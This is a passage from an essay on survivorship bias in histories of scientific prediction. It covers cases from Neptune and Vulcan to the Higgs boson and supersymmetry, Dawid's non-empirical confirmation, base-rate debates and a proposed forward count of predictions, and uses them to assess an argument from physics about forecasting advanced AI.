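Three pairs prove very little, especially when they were chosen because their outcomes differ. Assuming no ties, a feature unrelated to success would still score higher for the successful prediction in all three pairs one time in eight. With five such features, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%. Hindsight can also affect the scores. Le Verrier calculated a complete orbit for Vulcan, with a period of just under 20 days, and a scorer who didn't know the outcome might have given him full marks for precision. Outside these pairs, precision is a poor guide. Lowell gave a mass and positions for Planet X, and Mendeleev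 gave newtonium an atomic weight to two decimal places, but both predictions failed.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists are poorly placed to judge how secure their theories are, because they can compare a theory only with the rivals they have thought of. He points to repeated cases in which scientists accepted a theory as the only plausible one, but later generations preferred an alternative that nobody had conceived at the time, even though the earlier evidence supported it equally well. Stanford sees little reason to think today's scientists are better placed.

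In 1860 astronomers could compare two explanations for the drift in Mercury's orbit: an unseen planet, Vulcan, and a belt of small bodies. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested another, that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. But nobody could compare these with general relativity until Einstein completed it in 1915. As far as anyone knew in 1846, a theory of gravity that nobody had thought of yet might also have explained the motion of Uranus, in which case Galle would have found no planet.

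Stanford's argument is stronger against theories than against the objects that scientists infer from them. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to predict Neptune, and Einstein later replaced that theory without casting doubt on the planet's existence. A prediction can remain correct after the theory behind it is replaced if the new theory gives nearly the same answer in that case.

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the history of science. Lipton's *Tracking Track Records* describes a "miracle argument", that scientific theories must be true because their truth best explains their successful predictions, and a "disaster argument", that present theories must be false because past ones were. Survivorship bias can distort the miracle argument because its advocates start with successes. Advocates of the disaster argument start with failures, and their argument would be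 distorted if they listed only discarded theories.

### Right predictions from false theories

Fresnel's wave theory of light implied the bright spot that Arago found in the shadow of a disc. It also seemed to imply the ether, since Fresnel thought the waves needed a medium. Someone who took the spot as proof of the whole theory would have been wrong about the ether.

Defenders of science correctly reply that Fresnel's calculation used only the mathematics of waves, which physicists still accept, and did not depend on the ether. But hardly anyone at the time could have separated the mathematics from the ether. Nearly a century passed before most physicists accepted light waves without a medium.

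Vickers (2018) collects more cases in *The misleading evidence that fooled scientists for decades*. The eighteenth-century geologist James Hutton believed that the earth constantly renews itself to stay habitable for people. From this he correctly predicted that geologists would find veins of granite running through other rocks, and places where younger layers of rock lie at a sharp angle to the older ones beneath. Geologists still took his theory seriously a hundred years later, although the earth is not designed for people and Hutton knew nothing of the moving plates that build mountains.

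In 1811 Johann Friedrich Meckel predicted that human embryos would have gill slits, because he thought the embryos passed through the forms of less perfect animals, including fish. In 1827 anatomists found slits in the necks of embryos. Biologists now explain the slits by the common ancestry of humans and fish.

Exact numbers can mislead in the same way. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets, gave the frequencies of light from ionised helium correctly to several decimal places. Einstein reportedly said, "The theory of Bohr must then be right." In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld made the orbits elliptical, added relativity and derived a formula for the detailed pattern of light from hydrogen. Dirac's 1928 equation yields exactly the same formula, although it contains no orbits. The hydrogen measurements therefore supported a false picture of the atom as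 well as they supported the theory that led Dirac to the anti-electron.

Vickers thinks that such cases are rare and that radically false theories usually make false predictions. He doesn't count them, but selection bias may support his view. False theories that made a spectacular correct prediction are easier to remember than those that simply failed, so a collection of famous errors probably makes misleading success look too common. Even so, the cases show that a theory's correct predictions don't guarantee that its next one will be correct. The successful prediction of Neptune, for example, misled anyone who took it as a reason to trust the prediction of Vulcan.

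### Why physicists expected the LHC to find something

The best evidence that contemporaries could tell some predictions apart is a calculation that Benjamin Lee, Quigg and Hank Thacker published in 1977. It concerns collisions between W bosons. Because these particles have mass, they can be polarised along their direction of motion as well as across it. Without a Higgs boson, the calculated strength of the interaction between W bosons polarised along their motion grows with the square of the collision energy. At some point the theory would give probabilities that add up to more than 100%, which is impossible. Physicists call the rule that they must add up to exactly 100% *unitarity*. It sets a limit on how far the theory can work without a Higgs boson:

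highest collision energy = v × √(16π) ≈ 1.7 TeV

Here v is 246 GeV, a quantity that physicists knew from measurements of the weak force, and 1 TeV is 1,000 GeV. *Phenomenology of the Higgs at the hadron colliders* (2011), written before the discovery of the Higgs boson, gives this figure and a tighter limit of 1.2 TeV. A Higgs boson stops the growth, but only if it is not too heavy itself:

greatest Higgs mass = v × √(16π ÷ 3) ≈ 1 TeV

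A stricter form of the same condition lowers the second limit to about 710 GeV. Either way, a machine that could explore energies around 1 TeV would find a Higgs boson or something else that played the same role. *Collider Physics within the Standard Model* (2013) calls this "an important theorem". According to *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (2021), it was one of the main reasons for the LHC's energy, and physicists called it the "no-lose theorem".

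The theorem did not guarantee a Higgs boson. In his 2007 paper, Quigg listed several rivals, including a new force between undiscovered particles and extra dimensions. The W and Z bosons might also have begun to interact strongly. The calculation is an approximation that works only while interactions are weak. According to *Unitarity and the Forward Direction in Theories with Long-Range Forces* (2026), exceeding such a limit may show only that the approximation has failed. But strong interactions between W bosons would still have been a discovery.

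In 1859 astronomers could have made a similar either-or claim about Mercury. Its drift had to come from unseen matter, a fault in Newton's law or a mistake in the data, and one of these was the answer. Such a claim is more reliable than a prediction of which explanation is correct, because it only requires that one of them is.

Physicists also had evidence for the Higgs boson in particular. When an electron and a positron turn into two W bosons, three processes contribute. Each on its own would make the reaction far too common at high energies, but in the theory they largely cancel. Quigg points out that measurements at LEP agreed with this. A Higgs boson exactly cancels the remainder, which comes from the electron's mass. Quigg concluded that a particle with roughly the right properties would "almost surely" turn up.

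Supersymmetry had no such guarantee. Quigg calculated that superpartners should weigh less than about 1 TeV if they keep the Higgs boson light without an unlikely cancellation, but he added, "We do not have a proof that Nature is not fine tuned". The philosopher Richard Dawid and the physicist James Wells likewise note in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) that the general mass of the superpartners is a free parameter, which could in principle lie anywhere up to about 10¹⁸ GeV. The theory remains mathematically consistent even if it needs a very precise cancellation.

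In 2007 Quigg, a leading physicist, could state clearly that only one of the two predictions rested on a proof. He still thought it "highly likely" that the LHC would find both a Higgs boson and other new phenomena near 1 TeV.

Dawid and Wells argue that confidence in supersymmetry was reasonable, partly because it makes the strengths of three forces meet. The strengths come close to meeting even without supersymmetry, and Dawid and Wells estimate that fewer than 0.5% of randomly chosen strengths would come as close, or about 5% on the most generous assumption. They also tried random values for one of the charges that quarks and leptons carry. Only two of the 62 consistent sets fitted a grand unified theory, as the real charges do. These figures depend on how one chooses values "at random", and they support unification more directly than they support light superpartners. Dawid and Wells conclude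 that optimists should lower their confidence only moderately, even after the LHC failed to find any light superpartners. Their method requires past success in a field to affect how likely a new theory seems, so the answer depends partly on how complete a record of past predictions one uses.

### Recognising a good theory

John Wentworth, whose prediction about bacteria came up in the comments on Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, made a bolder claim there. He wrote that theories which work well in many new kinds of cases share a pattern that people can learn to recognise in advance. He thought that many people haven't noticed this pattern, and that to them the world seems full of narrow theories with nothing to show which ones are powerful. He knew no quick way to explain it, but recommended studying physics and economics and looking for uses of their ideas that don't resemble the familiar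 ones.

This is plausible up to a point, since experts often recognise things they can't describe, but someone with a bad theory may feel just as certain. Another commenter defended trusting one's own judgement in such cases, while conceding that a crackpot would reason the same way. Ngo replied that he was asking what outsiders should believe if they had no time to acquire the same intuitions, not what the person with the theory should believe.

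Wentworth's advice also has a selection problem. A student who learns from physics textbooks sees mainly theories that worked, and may learn what textbook theories look like without learning how they differ from failures. Thomson's vortex atoms in 1870 and Georgi and Glashow's SU(5) in 1974 would probably both have passed as powerful theories.

In a fair test, people who say they can see the pattern would judge theories whose outcomes they don't know. Obscure historical cases might work if the organisers removed names and dates, but physicists would recognise many of them. Pending predictions would be better, with the judgements published before the results. The organisers would need to include theories that failed or are likely to fail, and to compare the judges with ordinary physicists and with a simple rule such as "choose the more precise prediction". Someone guessing would have about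 a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 pairs right, so a test of that size could detect a strong ability. The test would take years, and its results would apply only to the kinds of theory in the sample, so success in physics would not show that the judges could recognise a good theory of advanced AI.

### Dawid's case for trusting untested theories

Dawid has tried to turn this kind of trust into an explicit argument. His main example is string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and has gone decades without an experimental test. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), he asks how likely such a theory is to be viable, meaning it would agree with all the data anyone could collect within a given range, such as up to a certain energy.

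He relies on three observations. Scientists have looked hard for alternatives to the theory and found none. The theory explains things that its inventors weren't trying to explain. And similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed when experimenters tested them, which is the basis of the *meta-inductive argument*. We would expect all three if few theories can fit the existing evidence, and if so, the one scientists have found is more likely to be right.

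Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, give a mathematical proof for the first observation. They assume that the number of possible alternatives is uncertain. The more there are, the more likely scientists are to find one, and the less likely it is that the theory they already have is correct. The difficulty of the problem also affects the search, but it is independent of the number of alternatives. It follows that failing to find one raises the theory's probability:

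P(theory is correct, given that nobody has found an alternative) > P(theory is correct)

The proof doesn't establish how much a failure to find alternatives supports a theory. Scientists may have failed because there are no alternatives or because the problem is too hard for them, and the failure makes both explanations more likely. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that theories can be confirmed without experiments.

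Dawid uses the meta-inductive argument to fill the gap. If similar theories have often succeeded, then scientists in the field are probably not overlooking many alternatives. In an invented example, a theory either has no alternatives and is right, or has nine that fit the evidence equally well, which leaves it a 10% chance. Suppose that 74% of similar theories have come true, whether or not anyone knew of rivals to them. This implies a 71% chance that there are no alternatives, since 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.1 = 0.74. Now suppose that 74% is the rate in a retold record, and that writers retold successes five times as often as failures, so the true rate is 36%. The table shows the theory's chances after scientists have searched for alternatives and found none:

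| Chance of missing all nine alternatives | If 74% of similar theories succeeded | If 36% succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (easy problem) | 93% | 70% |
| 90% (hard problem) | 76% | 38% |

When the problem is hard, as in fundamental physics, the failed search raises trust in the theory by only about two percentage points. Nearly all the trust comes from the record of similar theories, so survivorship bias in that record biases the conclusion almost as much.

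Dawid and colleagues assume, without counting, that "a substantial share" of similar theories have been confirmed, and suggest using this to estimate the number of alternatives. Dawid's prime example of past success is the Standard Model, but its record reflects selection. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) also questions whether general relativity belongs on the list of past successes, since it had rivals and Einstein was checking it against Mercury's orbit as he worked.

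A proper record would also include failed theories that seemed to have no alternatives. Lorentz thought Fresnel's ether had none, and Georgi and Glashow presented SU(5) as the inescapable conclusion of a series of hypotheses. The physicist Carlo Rovelli argues in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that any theory, right or wrong, has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, which may be false.

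Choosing the wrong reference class causes a related problem. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) attributes the real successes of naturalness to arguments from symmetry and from the independence of physics at different scales. Those successes don't support using a numerical measure of fine-tuning to judge whether a theory is plausible, as many physicists did with supersymmetry.

Dawid replies that he doesn't claim his arguments can establish a theory, and that no theory in any science has ever been conclusively confirmed without experiments. He also holds that none of the three arguments is strong alone. The absence of alternatives helps define which past theories count as similar, so a failed theory with many known rivals would not count against string theory. This restriction is reasonable if it covers successes and failures alike. His strongest recent example of physicists trusting a theory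 before the evidence came in is the Higgs mechanism. By his account, they trusted the general mechanism but left its details open, much as the no-lose theorem did.

In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), Dawid answers the charge that almost any theory could pass his tests by arguing that they are demanding enough to be informative. He adds that they give scientists a reason to pursue rival theories, not to suppress them. That fits his argument, because failing to find alternatives means little unless people have seriously looked for them. In his 2017 paper, he concedes the main point about the record, that how far to trust such arguments depends on how reliable they have been in the past.

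## Counting all the predictions

Dawid's case for untested theories and the argument from physics both depend on how often similar predictions have come true. To measure this, researchers have to decide what to count, where to look, who should grade the results, and how to treat predictions that are still pending. Some of these decisions can double or halve the measured success rate, so researchers should make them before seeing the count.

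### What counts as one prediction

Most predictions contain several claims. Many early papers on the top quark, for example, count as successes if judged on the quark's existence but as failures if judged on its mass.

Revised predictions cause a similar problem. Suppose a theorist predicts a particle, raises its predicted mass after each of four failed searches, and the particle is found in the fifth. Counting every version of the prediction gives a success rate of 20%. Counting only the last version, as a textbook would, gives 100%, and counting only the first gives zero.

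Rival predictions limit the success rate. If ten theorists explain one anomaly by proposing ten incompatible objects, at most one of them is right, so the rate can't exceed 10% however able they are. If we instead count the anomaly once and ask whether any of the ten was right, the rate could be 100%. We can use the first figure to judge how far to trust one theorist, and the second to judge how far to trust a whole field to include the right answer among its guesses.

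Several predictions can also fail because of one mistake, as Mendeleev's did among the rare earths. Statisticians can keep all of them in the count but treat them as less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases:

effective number of predictions = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of predictions in each related group. The correlation ρ is 0 if the outcomes in a group are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With 100 predictions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 33. The success rate doesn't change, but it becomes much less certain. This method treats successes that share a cause the same way as failures that do, unlike merging only the failures.

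### Confidence and grading

A plain count gives a passing suggestion the same weight as a firm claim. Suppose a theorist makes two predictions with 90% confidence and eight with 10% confidence, and one of each kind comes true. The plain success rate is 20%, but weighting each prediction by its confidence raises it to 38%. It may be fairer to compare the results with the number of successes the theorist expected, which was 2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.6. The actual total of two is not far below that, and this comparison doesn't penalize theorists for publishing long shots they labeled as such.

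Few scientists attach probabilities to their predictions, so graders have to infer them from the wording. Dirac's remark that it would be surprising if nature had made no use of monopoles could mean a 60% or a 95% chance that they exist.

Grading errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 predictions came true. A grader recognises all 10 but also accepts 5% of the 90 failures, perhaps because a vague description fits something that scientists found later. This adds 4.5 false successes on average, so the measured rate becomes 14.5%, and nearly a third of the apparent successes aren't real. A grader who instead missed 5% of the true successes would lower the rate only to 9.5%.

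### Waiting for an answer

In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to account for energy that seemed to vanish when certain atomic nuclei emit electrons. Neutrinos hardly interact with matter. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected them 26 years later, in 1956, using a nuclear reactor, a source that did not exist when Pauli made his proposal. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it 48 years later, in 2012. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them directly 99 years later, in 2015.

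At the end of 1955, two of these predictions had been made and neither had succeeded. By 1970 one of the three had succeeded, by 2013 two had, and by 2016 all three had. Because all three succeeded, they show how long a success can take but not how often predictions succeed. The length of a wait can also depend on what evidence a grader accepts. By 1979 astronomers had measured a pair of dense stars spiralling together at about the rate expected if gravitational waves were carrying away their energy. Accepting this indirect evidence would shorten the longest wait to 63 years.

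Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but they do know that each has survived at least until the end of the trial. Their standard methods use that partial information, and the same approach works for predictions. Take eight examples, chosen only to show the arithmetic:

| Prediction | Years waited by 2026 | Outcome | Final weight |
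|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-electron, 1931 | 1 | Confirmed | 12.5% |
| Proton decay in the simplest SU(5) theory, 1974 | 9 | Refuted | 12.5% |
| Planet Nine, 2016 | 10 so far | Pending | Passed on |
| Neutrino, 1930 | 26 | Confirmed | 15% |
| Higgs boson, 1964 | 48 | Confirmed | 15% |
| Vulcan, 1859 | 56 | Refuted | 15% |
| Magnetic monopole, 1931 | 95 so far | Pending | Passed on |
| Gravitational waves, 1916 | 99 | Confirmed | 30% |

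Each prediction starts with an eighth of the total weight, or 12.5%. Nobody knows what will become of Planet Nine, so its weight goes in equal parts to the five predictions with longer waits, which then have 15% each. The monopole later passes on its 15% to gravitational waves, the only prediction that took longer. Adding up the weights of the confirmed predictions gives the success rate:

| Treatment of pending predictions | Success rate |
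|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 4 of 8, or 50% |
| Left out | 4 of 6, or 67% |
| Unfinished waits, success within 50 years | 42.5% |
| Unfinished waits, success within 100 years | 72.5% |

The 100-year figure is fragile because 30 of its 72.5 points come from gravitational waves alone. The method also assumes that a pending prediction has the same prospects as others that have waited as long, which probably overstates its chances. One good observation can confirm that an object exists, but often no experiment can rule it out, as with monopoles too heavy for any accelerator to make. False predictions are therefore more likely than true ones to stay pending forever.

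The 50-year figure is safer. Planet Nine is the only one of the eight predictions that is still unresolved and less than 50 years old, so the true figure for this sample must be either 37.5% or 50%.

Some predictions are never resolved because scientists stop caring about them. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology are usually neither refuted nor confirmed, but "fade away as people lose interest". Physicists likewise lost interest in unparticles without confirming or refuting them. A count should list such predictions separately, because calling them pending suggests that someone is still trying to test them.

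### Random samples from reference books

Philosophers have tried a few times to replace hand-picked examples with samples. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen abandoned theories and entities, including phlogiston and the ether, to argue that success is a poor sign of truth. Others used the list to support the pessimistic induction, the argument that present theories are probably false too. Mizrahi (2012) rejected this argument in *The Pessimistic Induction*, partly because Laudan had not chosen his examples at random.

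Mizrahi searched four Oxford reference works for the word "theory", found 124 instances, and used a random number generator to pick 40. He judged that scientists had abandoned 15% of them. Counting the theories still under debate as false raised the figure to 27%.

*A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a blog post, points out that three of the four books seem to be guides to present-day science, where discarded theories are less likely to appear. This is survivorship bias again, because the sampling was random but the list was already missing many of the failures. The post adds that scientists have had less time to find evidence against recent theories.

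In a later paper, *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched three of the books for "theory", "entity" and "posit" (something whose existence a theory assumes). From 1,046 entries he again drew 40, and classed 32 as accepted, three as abandoned and five as debated. He replied to the first concern that the dictionaries do contain some discarded ideas, such as phlogiston.

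Some of his grades are questionable, and a second person grading the list would probably have challenged them. He listed "jumping genes" as debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. He listed epigenesis as abandoned, although biologists accept its central idea, that the parts of an embryo form gradually instead of being there from the start. Changing both grades to accepted would raise the accepted share from 80% to 85%.

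The sample also isn't limited to predictions of unseen objects, which the argument from physics is about. Quarks began as such a prediction, but most of the accepted entries, such as oxidation and ionization energy, did not. The 80% figure is the share of these reference books' content that scientists still accept, not the success rate of such predictions.

Mizrahi's other evidence is weaker. He took 50 search results from life-science articles published between 1982 and 2016 and found 32 current posits, more than twice as many as the 12 abandoned ones on Laudan's list. But the length of Laudan's list reflects only how many examples he chose to give, and recent articles naturally discuss things scientists now accept.

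He also cites Ludwig Fahrbach's estimate that the entries on Laudan's list date from when the first 5% of all scientific work was done, while about half of all scientific work dates from the last 15 to 20 years. Sampling theories in proportion to the amount of work done in each period would correct Laudan's emphasis on old theories, but the sample would consist largely of ideas too recent for anyone to have tested thoroughly.

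### Case studies and actuaries

Donovan, Laudan and Laudan (1988), in *Scrutinizing Science*, organised a more detailed test. They broke down accounts of scientific change by Thomas Kuhn and others into separate claims, which the book's contributors compared with historical episodes. For example, Laudan and his colleagues took from Kuhn the claim that scientists begin to lose faith in their guiding assumptions when empirical difficulties persist. The editors concluded that large-scale theories matter in the physical sciences, but found no good support for the claim that novel predictions are important. This fits Scerri and Worrall's view of how chemists came to accept the periodic table.

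The design had weaknesses. In a seminar handout, *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, Perry (2022) notes that all the cases came from the physical sciences and that only one author studied each. Perry also reports the philosopher Thomas Nickles's objection that powerful scientific methods nearly always depend on the particular problem, so a search for general rules may be misguided. In any case, the claims concern how scientists treat theories, so a historian could confirm them all without learning how often predictions come true.

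The psychologist Paul Meehl regarded the scientific method as a few strict rules and a loose set of rules of thumb. In *Cliometric Metatheory*, he called for an "actuarial approach" to the history of science. Actuaries judge a driver's risk from the records of many drivers rather than from a few memorable accidents. Similarly, researchers would sample many past episodes, record the features of each theory, and find out which features went with later success.

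Faust and Meehl (1992) argued in *Using scientific methods to resolve questions in the history and philosophy* that many debates about science need better methods of sampling the historical record. They hoped the results would also help working scientists decide which theories to trust. Faust and Meehl (2002) presented meta-scientific studies in *Using Meta‐Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions* as a supplement to case studies rather than a replacement.

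Meehl's programme comes closest to what a count of predictions requires, and researchers could use it to test whether precision or expert agreement helps identify the good ones. But it does not measure how often predictions of unseen phenomena succeed, and neither do Mizrahi's samples or *Scrutinizing Science*.

### Is there a rate to find?

Some philosophers doubt that the history of science has a meaningful success rate. Their dispute is mostly about a different base rate, the share of theories that are true. It began with the miracle argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected that this argument ignores how rare true theories might be.

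Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the objection with a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Similarly, if true theories were rare enough, most successful theories could be false even though success was a good test of truth.

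Magnus and Callender think nobody can find out how rare true theories are, because it is impossible to count, or even fairly sample, all the theories that scientists have considered. They ask, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Counting only the theories that scientists adopted doesn't help, because scientists adopted them partly for their success. Magnus and Callender quote Peter Lewis, who wrote in 2001 that only a thorough survey of past theories, "true and false, successful and unsuccessful", could settle the matter, and that its difficulty might explain why nobody had attempted one.

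Magnus and Callender's objection is less damaging to a count of predicted objects. They point out that a patient with the disease eventually develops symptoms, but true theories "will merely continue to be true". A predicted planet is more like the disease, since astronomers may eventually see it. Magnus and Callender also accept base rates in arguments about particular things. For example, when physicists discovered the W boson, they could estimate how often other processes would look like it. It is still hard to decide what counts as one theory, and the same problem applies to predictions.

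Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied to Howson in 2018 that the frequency of success in a field contains information about how many of its theories are true. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, sets out and defends their argument. In the simplest case, every true theory makes successful predictions and a fraction k of false theories succeed by luck. Then:

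share of theories that are true = (success rate − k) ÷ (1 − k)

In the medical test, about 5.1% of people test positive and k is 5%, so the formula correctly gives one in 1,000. If 20% of the theories in a field succeed and k is still 5%, about 16% of the theories are true. Dividing this by the success rate gives a 79% chance that a successful theory is true. If the success rate is only 6%, that chance falls to 18%.

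The reply therefore avoids Howson's objection only if someone can supply an unbiased success rate. By the selection formula, a rate of 6% would look like 20% if successes were about four times as likely as failures to appear in the record. Dawid and Hartmann did not claim to have counted theories, and they left open whether k is small.

Florian Boge asked why the success of earlier theories should be evidence about a new one. He imagined weather forecasters in ancient Greece who have been right fairly often. Should we trust a newcomer just because she also talks about the weather? Nyström answers that if we know nothing else about a theory, we should treat it as a random draw from its field, and that anyone who thinks it differs should say how. This seems right, but we usually know something else. Nyström also concedes that a field may have too few tested theories to give a reliable rate,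 so the answer would depend heavily on one's prior beliefs.

Other philosophers deny that the miracle argument commits a fallacy. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that the charge wrongly assumes someone picked the theories at random. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) maintains that people can neglect a base rate only if they have access to it. Neither reply gives the base rate. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, doubts that any purely probabilistic version of the argument will succeed. Even so, according to Nyström, Dyck thinks pursuing Dawid and Hartmann's kind of analysis may be the best option.

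*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only "well-established" theories, not current theories in general. This narrows the reference class, which is reasonable if people apply the label before they know the outcome. It would not remove the problem for predictions, because Newton's theory of gravity was as well established when Le Verrier predicted Vulcan as when he predicted Neptune.

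### A tally of 61 predictions

The six histories above contain enough predictions to show how much the counting rules matter. The first table uses Lente's list for Mendeleev. It counts Einstein's 1911 and 1915 values for the bending of light as separate predictions, leaves out the particle at 750 GeV, and puts unparticles in the last column.

| Case | Confirmed | Failed | Pending or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
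| The ether | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mendeleev's elements | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Unseen planets and companion stars | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| The bending of starlight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dirac's predictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Particles since the 1960s | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 31 | 8 |

The four failures in the last case are proton decay in the simplest SU(5) theory, superpartners light enough for LEP to detect, heavy neutrinos as dark matter, and the original axion. The pending predictions include later versions of the same ideas, which a stricter grader might not count separately.

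| Counting rule | Confirmed | Counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending and dropped predictions left out | 22 | 53 | 42% |
| Pending and dropped predictions counted as failures | 22 | 61 | 36% |
| Left out, with repeated failures merged | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Left out, with repeated failures and related successes merged | 17 | 38 | 45% |
| Left out, with 500 diphoton papers added as failures | 22 | 553 | 4% |

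When repeated failures are merged, Mendeleev's five errors among the rare earths count as one failure and Pickering's seven planets count as another. The fourth rule also merges successes that share a method or theory, such as the companions of Sirius and Procyon, or the W, Z and Higgs bosons.

Other ways of calculating the figure of about 40% give similar results, but this doesn't make it reliable, because they all use the same selected cases. Leaving out Mendeleev, who supplies more than a third of the predictions, gives 41%, and averaging the six cases' separate rates gives 40%. Each of the 61 predictions is included because it was a famous success, an instructive failure or part of the record of someone already famous. The count omits predictions by obscure theorists that failed without teaching anyone a lesson, as well as obscure predictions that came true. Nobody knows how many there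 are of either kind. Another author could get a rate of 20% or 70% by choosing different histories, even if they described each one accurately.

### Following predictions forward

A better count would start from journals instead of famous outcomes. Researchers would choose a few physics journals and draw the years at random. If they chose the years themselves, they might pick 1964 because they know Peter Higgs's paper appeared then.

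Two people would independently read every paper in those volumes and list each claim that some unobserved object exists. They would record the properties the author gave the object, how confident the author sounded, any test the author proposed, and whether the claim revised an earlier one or shared an assumption with others. A separate group would judge what had happened to each prediction 10, 25 and 50 years after publication. These graders would see the claims without the authors' names, though they would recognise some of the claims anyway. The researchers would publish the counting rules in advance and report how often the graders disagreed.

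Following each prediction for the same length of time would keep older ones from having longer to succeed. Predictions in volumes published before 1976 could already be followed for 50 years. Those in more recent volumes would better reflect how physicists work now, but many would still be pending, so the study should sample predictions from each decade and report the decades separately.

If the true success rate were about 10%, measuring it to within three percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 380 independent predictions. If the predictions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, it would take about 1,150. Many papers contain no such prediction, so the readers might have to go through tens of thousands of pages. A trial with one year of one journal would show how much work the full study would need and whether two readers can agree on what counts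 as a prediction.

The result would still apply only to predictions those journals published. Researchers could also start such a list with this year's journals. They would wait decades for a result, but nobody compiling the list could know which predictions would succeed.

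## How far the corrected rate weakens the argument from physics

Nobody has yet followed predictions forward in this way, so anyone judging the argument from physics has to use rough or invented rates. Even rough rates show which part of the argument depends on the rate and how much an error in it would matter.

### The premise that needs a base rate

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

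1. Physicists have used theory to predict things nobody had observed, and some of those things turned out to exist.
2. When the theory behind such a prediction was compelling, the prediction usually came true.
3. The theory behind some predictions about advanced AI is compelling in the same way.
4. Therefore, those predictions will probably come true.

Only premise 2 depends on a base rate. Dawid's meta-inductive argument relies on the same premise. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) describes that argument as an inference from "regular predictive success in a research field". A list of ten successes can't show that success was regular, because it leaves out the failures.

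A weak form of the argument drops premise 2 and concludes only that people can sometimes use theory to predict undiscovered things. The prediction of Neptune would be enough to establish that even if physicists had made 10,000 failed predictions for every success. Selection bias therefore doesn't undermine the weak form. This form is a reply to the claim that nobody can know anything about a technology before it exists, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use the story of Szilard to make that reply.

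But the weak form gives no reason to believe any particular prediction. A writer who wants to give one needs the strong form, which says that a compelling theory is probably right about unseen things. Famous successes are good evidence for the weak form but poor evidence for the strong one, and a reader can easily mistake evidence for the weak form for evidence for the strong one.

### The calculation in odds

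Bayes' theorem is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the prediction were true than if it were false. In the invented example from the first section, 10% of predictions come true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, so reaching that level takes evidence with a strength of 9 × 9 = 81. Someone who knows only the retold record starts at 74%, or odds of about 2.78 to 1, and seems to need a strength of only 9 ÷ 2.78, or about 3.2.

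The first figure is 25 times the second because, in the example, writers retell successes 25 times as often as failures. Selection multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the retelling rates, so it divides the evidence a reader seems to need by the same ratio, however sure the reader wants to be.

| Share of predictions that come true | Strength needed to reach 90% | Where evidence of strength 3.2 leads |
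|---|---|---|
| 74% (the retold record) | 3.2 | 90% |
| 40% (close to Lente's count for Mendeleev) | 13.5 | 68% |
| 10% (the true rate in the example) | 81 | 26% |
| 4% (the tally of 61 with the diphoton papers added) | 217 | 12% |

The last column shows how likely the prediction is to be right when someone stops looking for evidence at an apparent 90%. It is still more likely than not to be right if the true rate is 40%, but probably wrong if the rate is 10%. Reaching 99% takes much stronger evidence, with a strength of 36 from a start of 74%, about 150 from 40%, and 891 from 10%.

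Two independent tests could provide a strength of 81 if each result were nine times as likely for a true prediction as for a false one. That is 6.3 bits, far fewer than the 27 Yudkowsky thinks a physicist needs to find the right theory at all.

The harder problem is finding evidence that raises a theory's odds above the base rate. If that rate was calculated from compelling theories, being compelling doesn't raise the odds further. SU(5) and supersymmetry were elegant, fitted the known facts and had distinguished supporters. A theory of advanced AI needs something that failed theories usually lacked to raise its odds much.

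### Can a good argument make the base rate irrelevant?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation with Ngo, dxu defended Yudkowsky by claiming that the case for some theories is so strong that it "screens off" doubts based on track records. One piece of information screens off another if knowing the first makes the second useless. In Magnus and Callender's medical example, a doctor who can see the microbe under a microscope no longer needs to know how rare the disease is.

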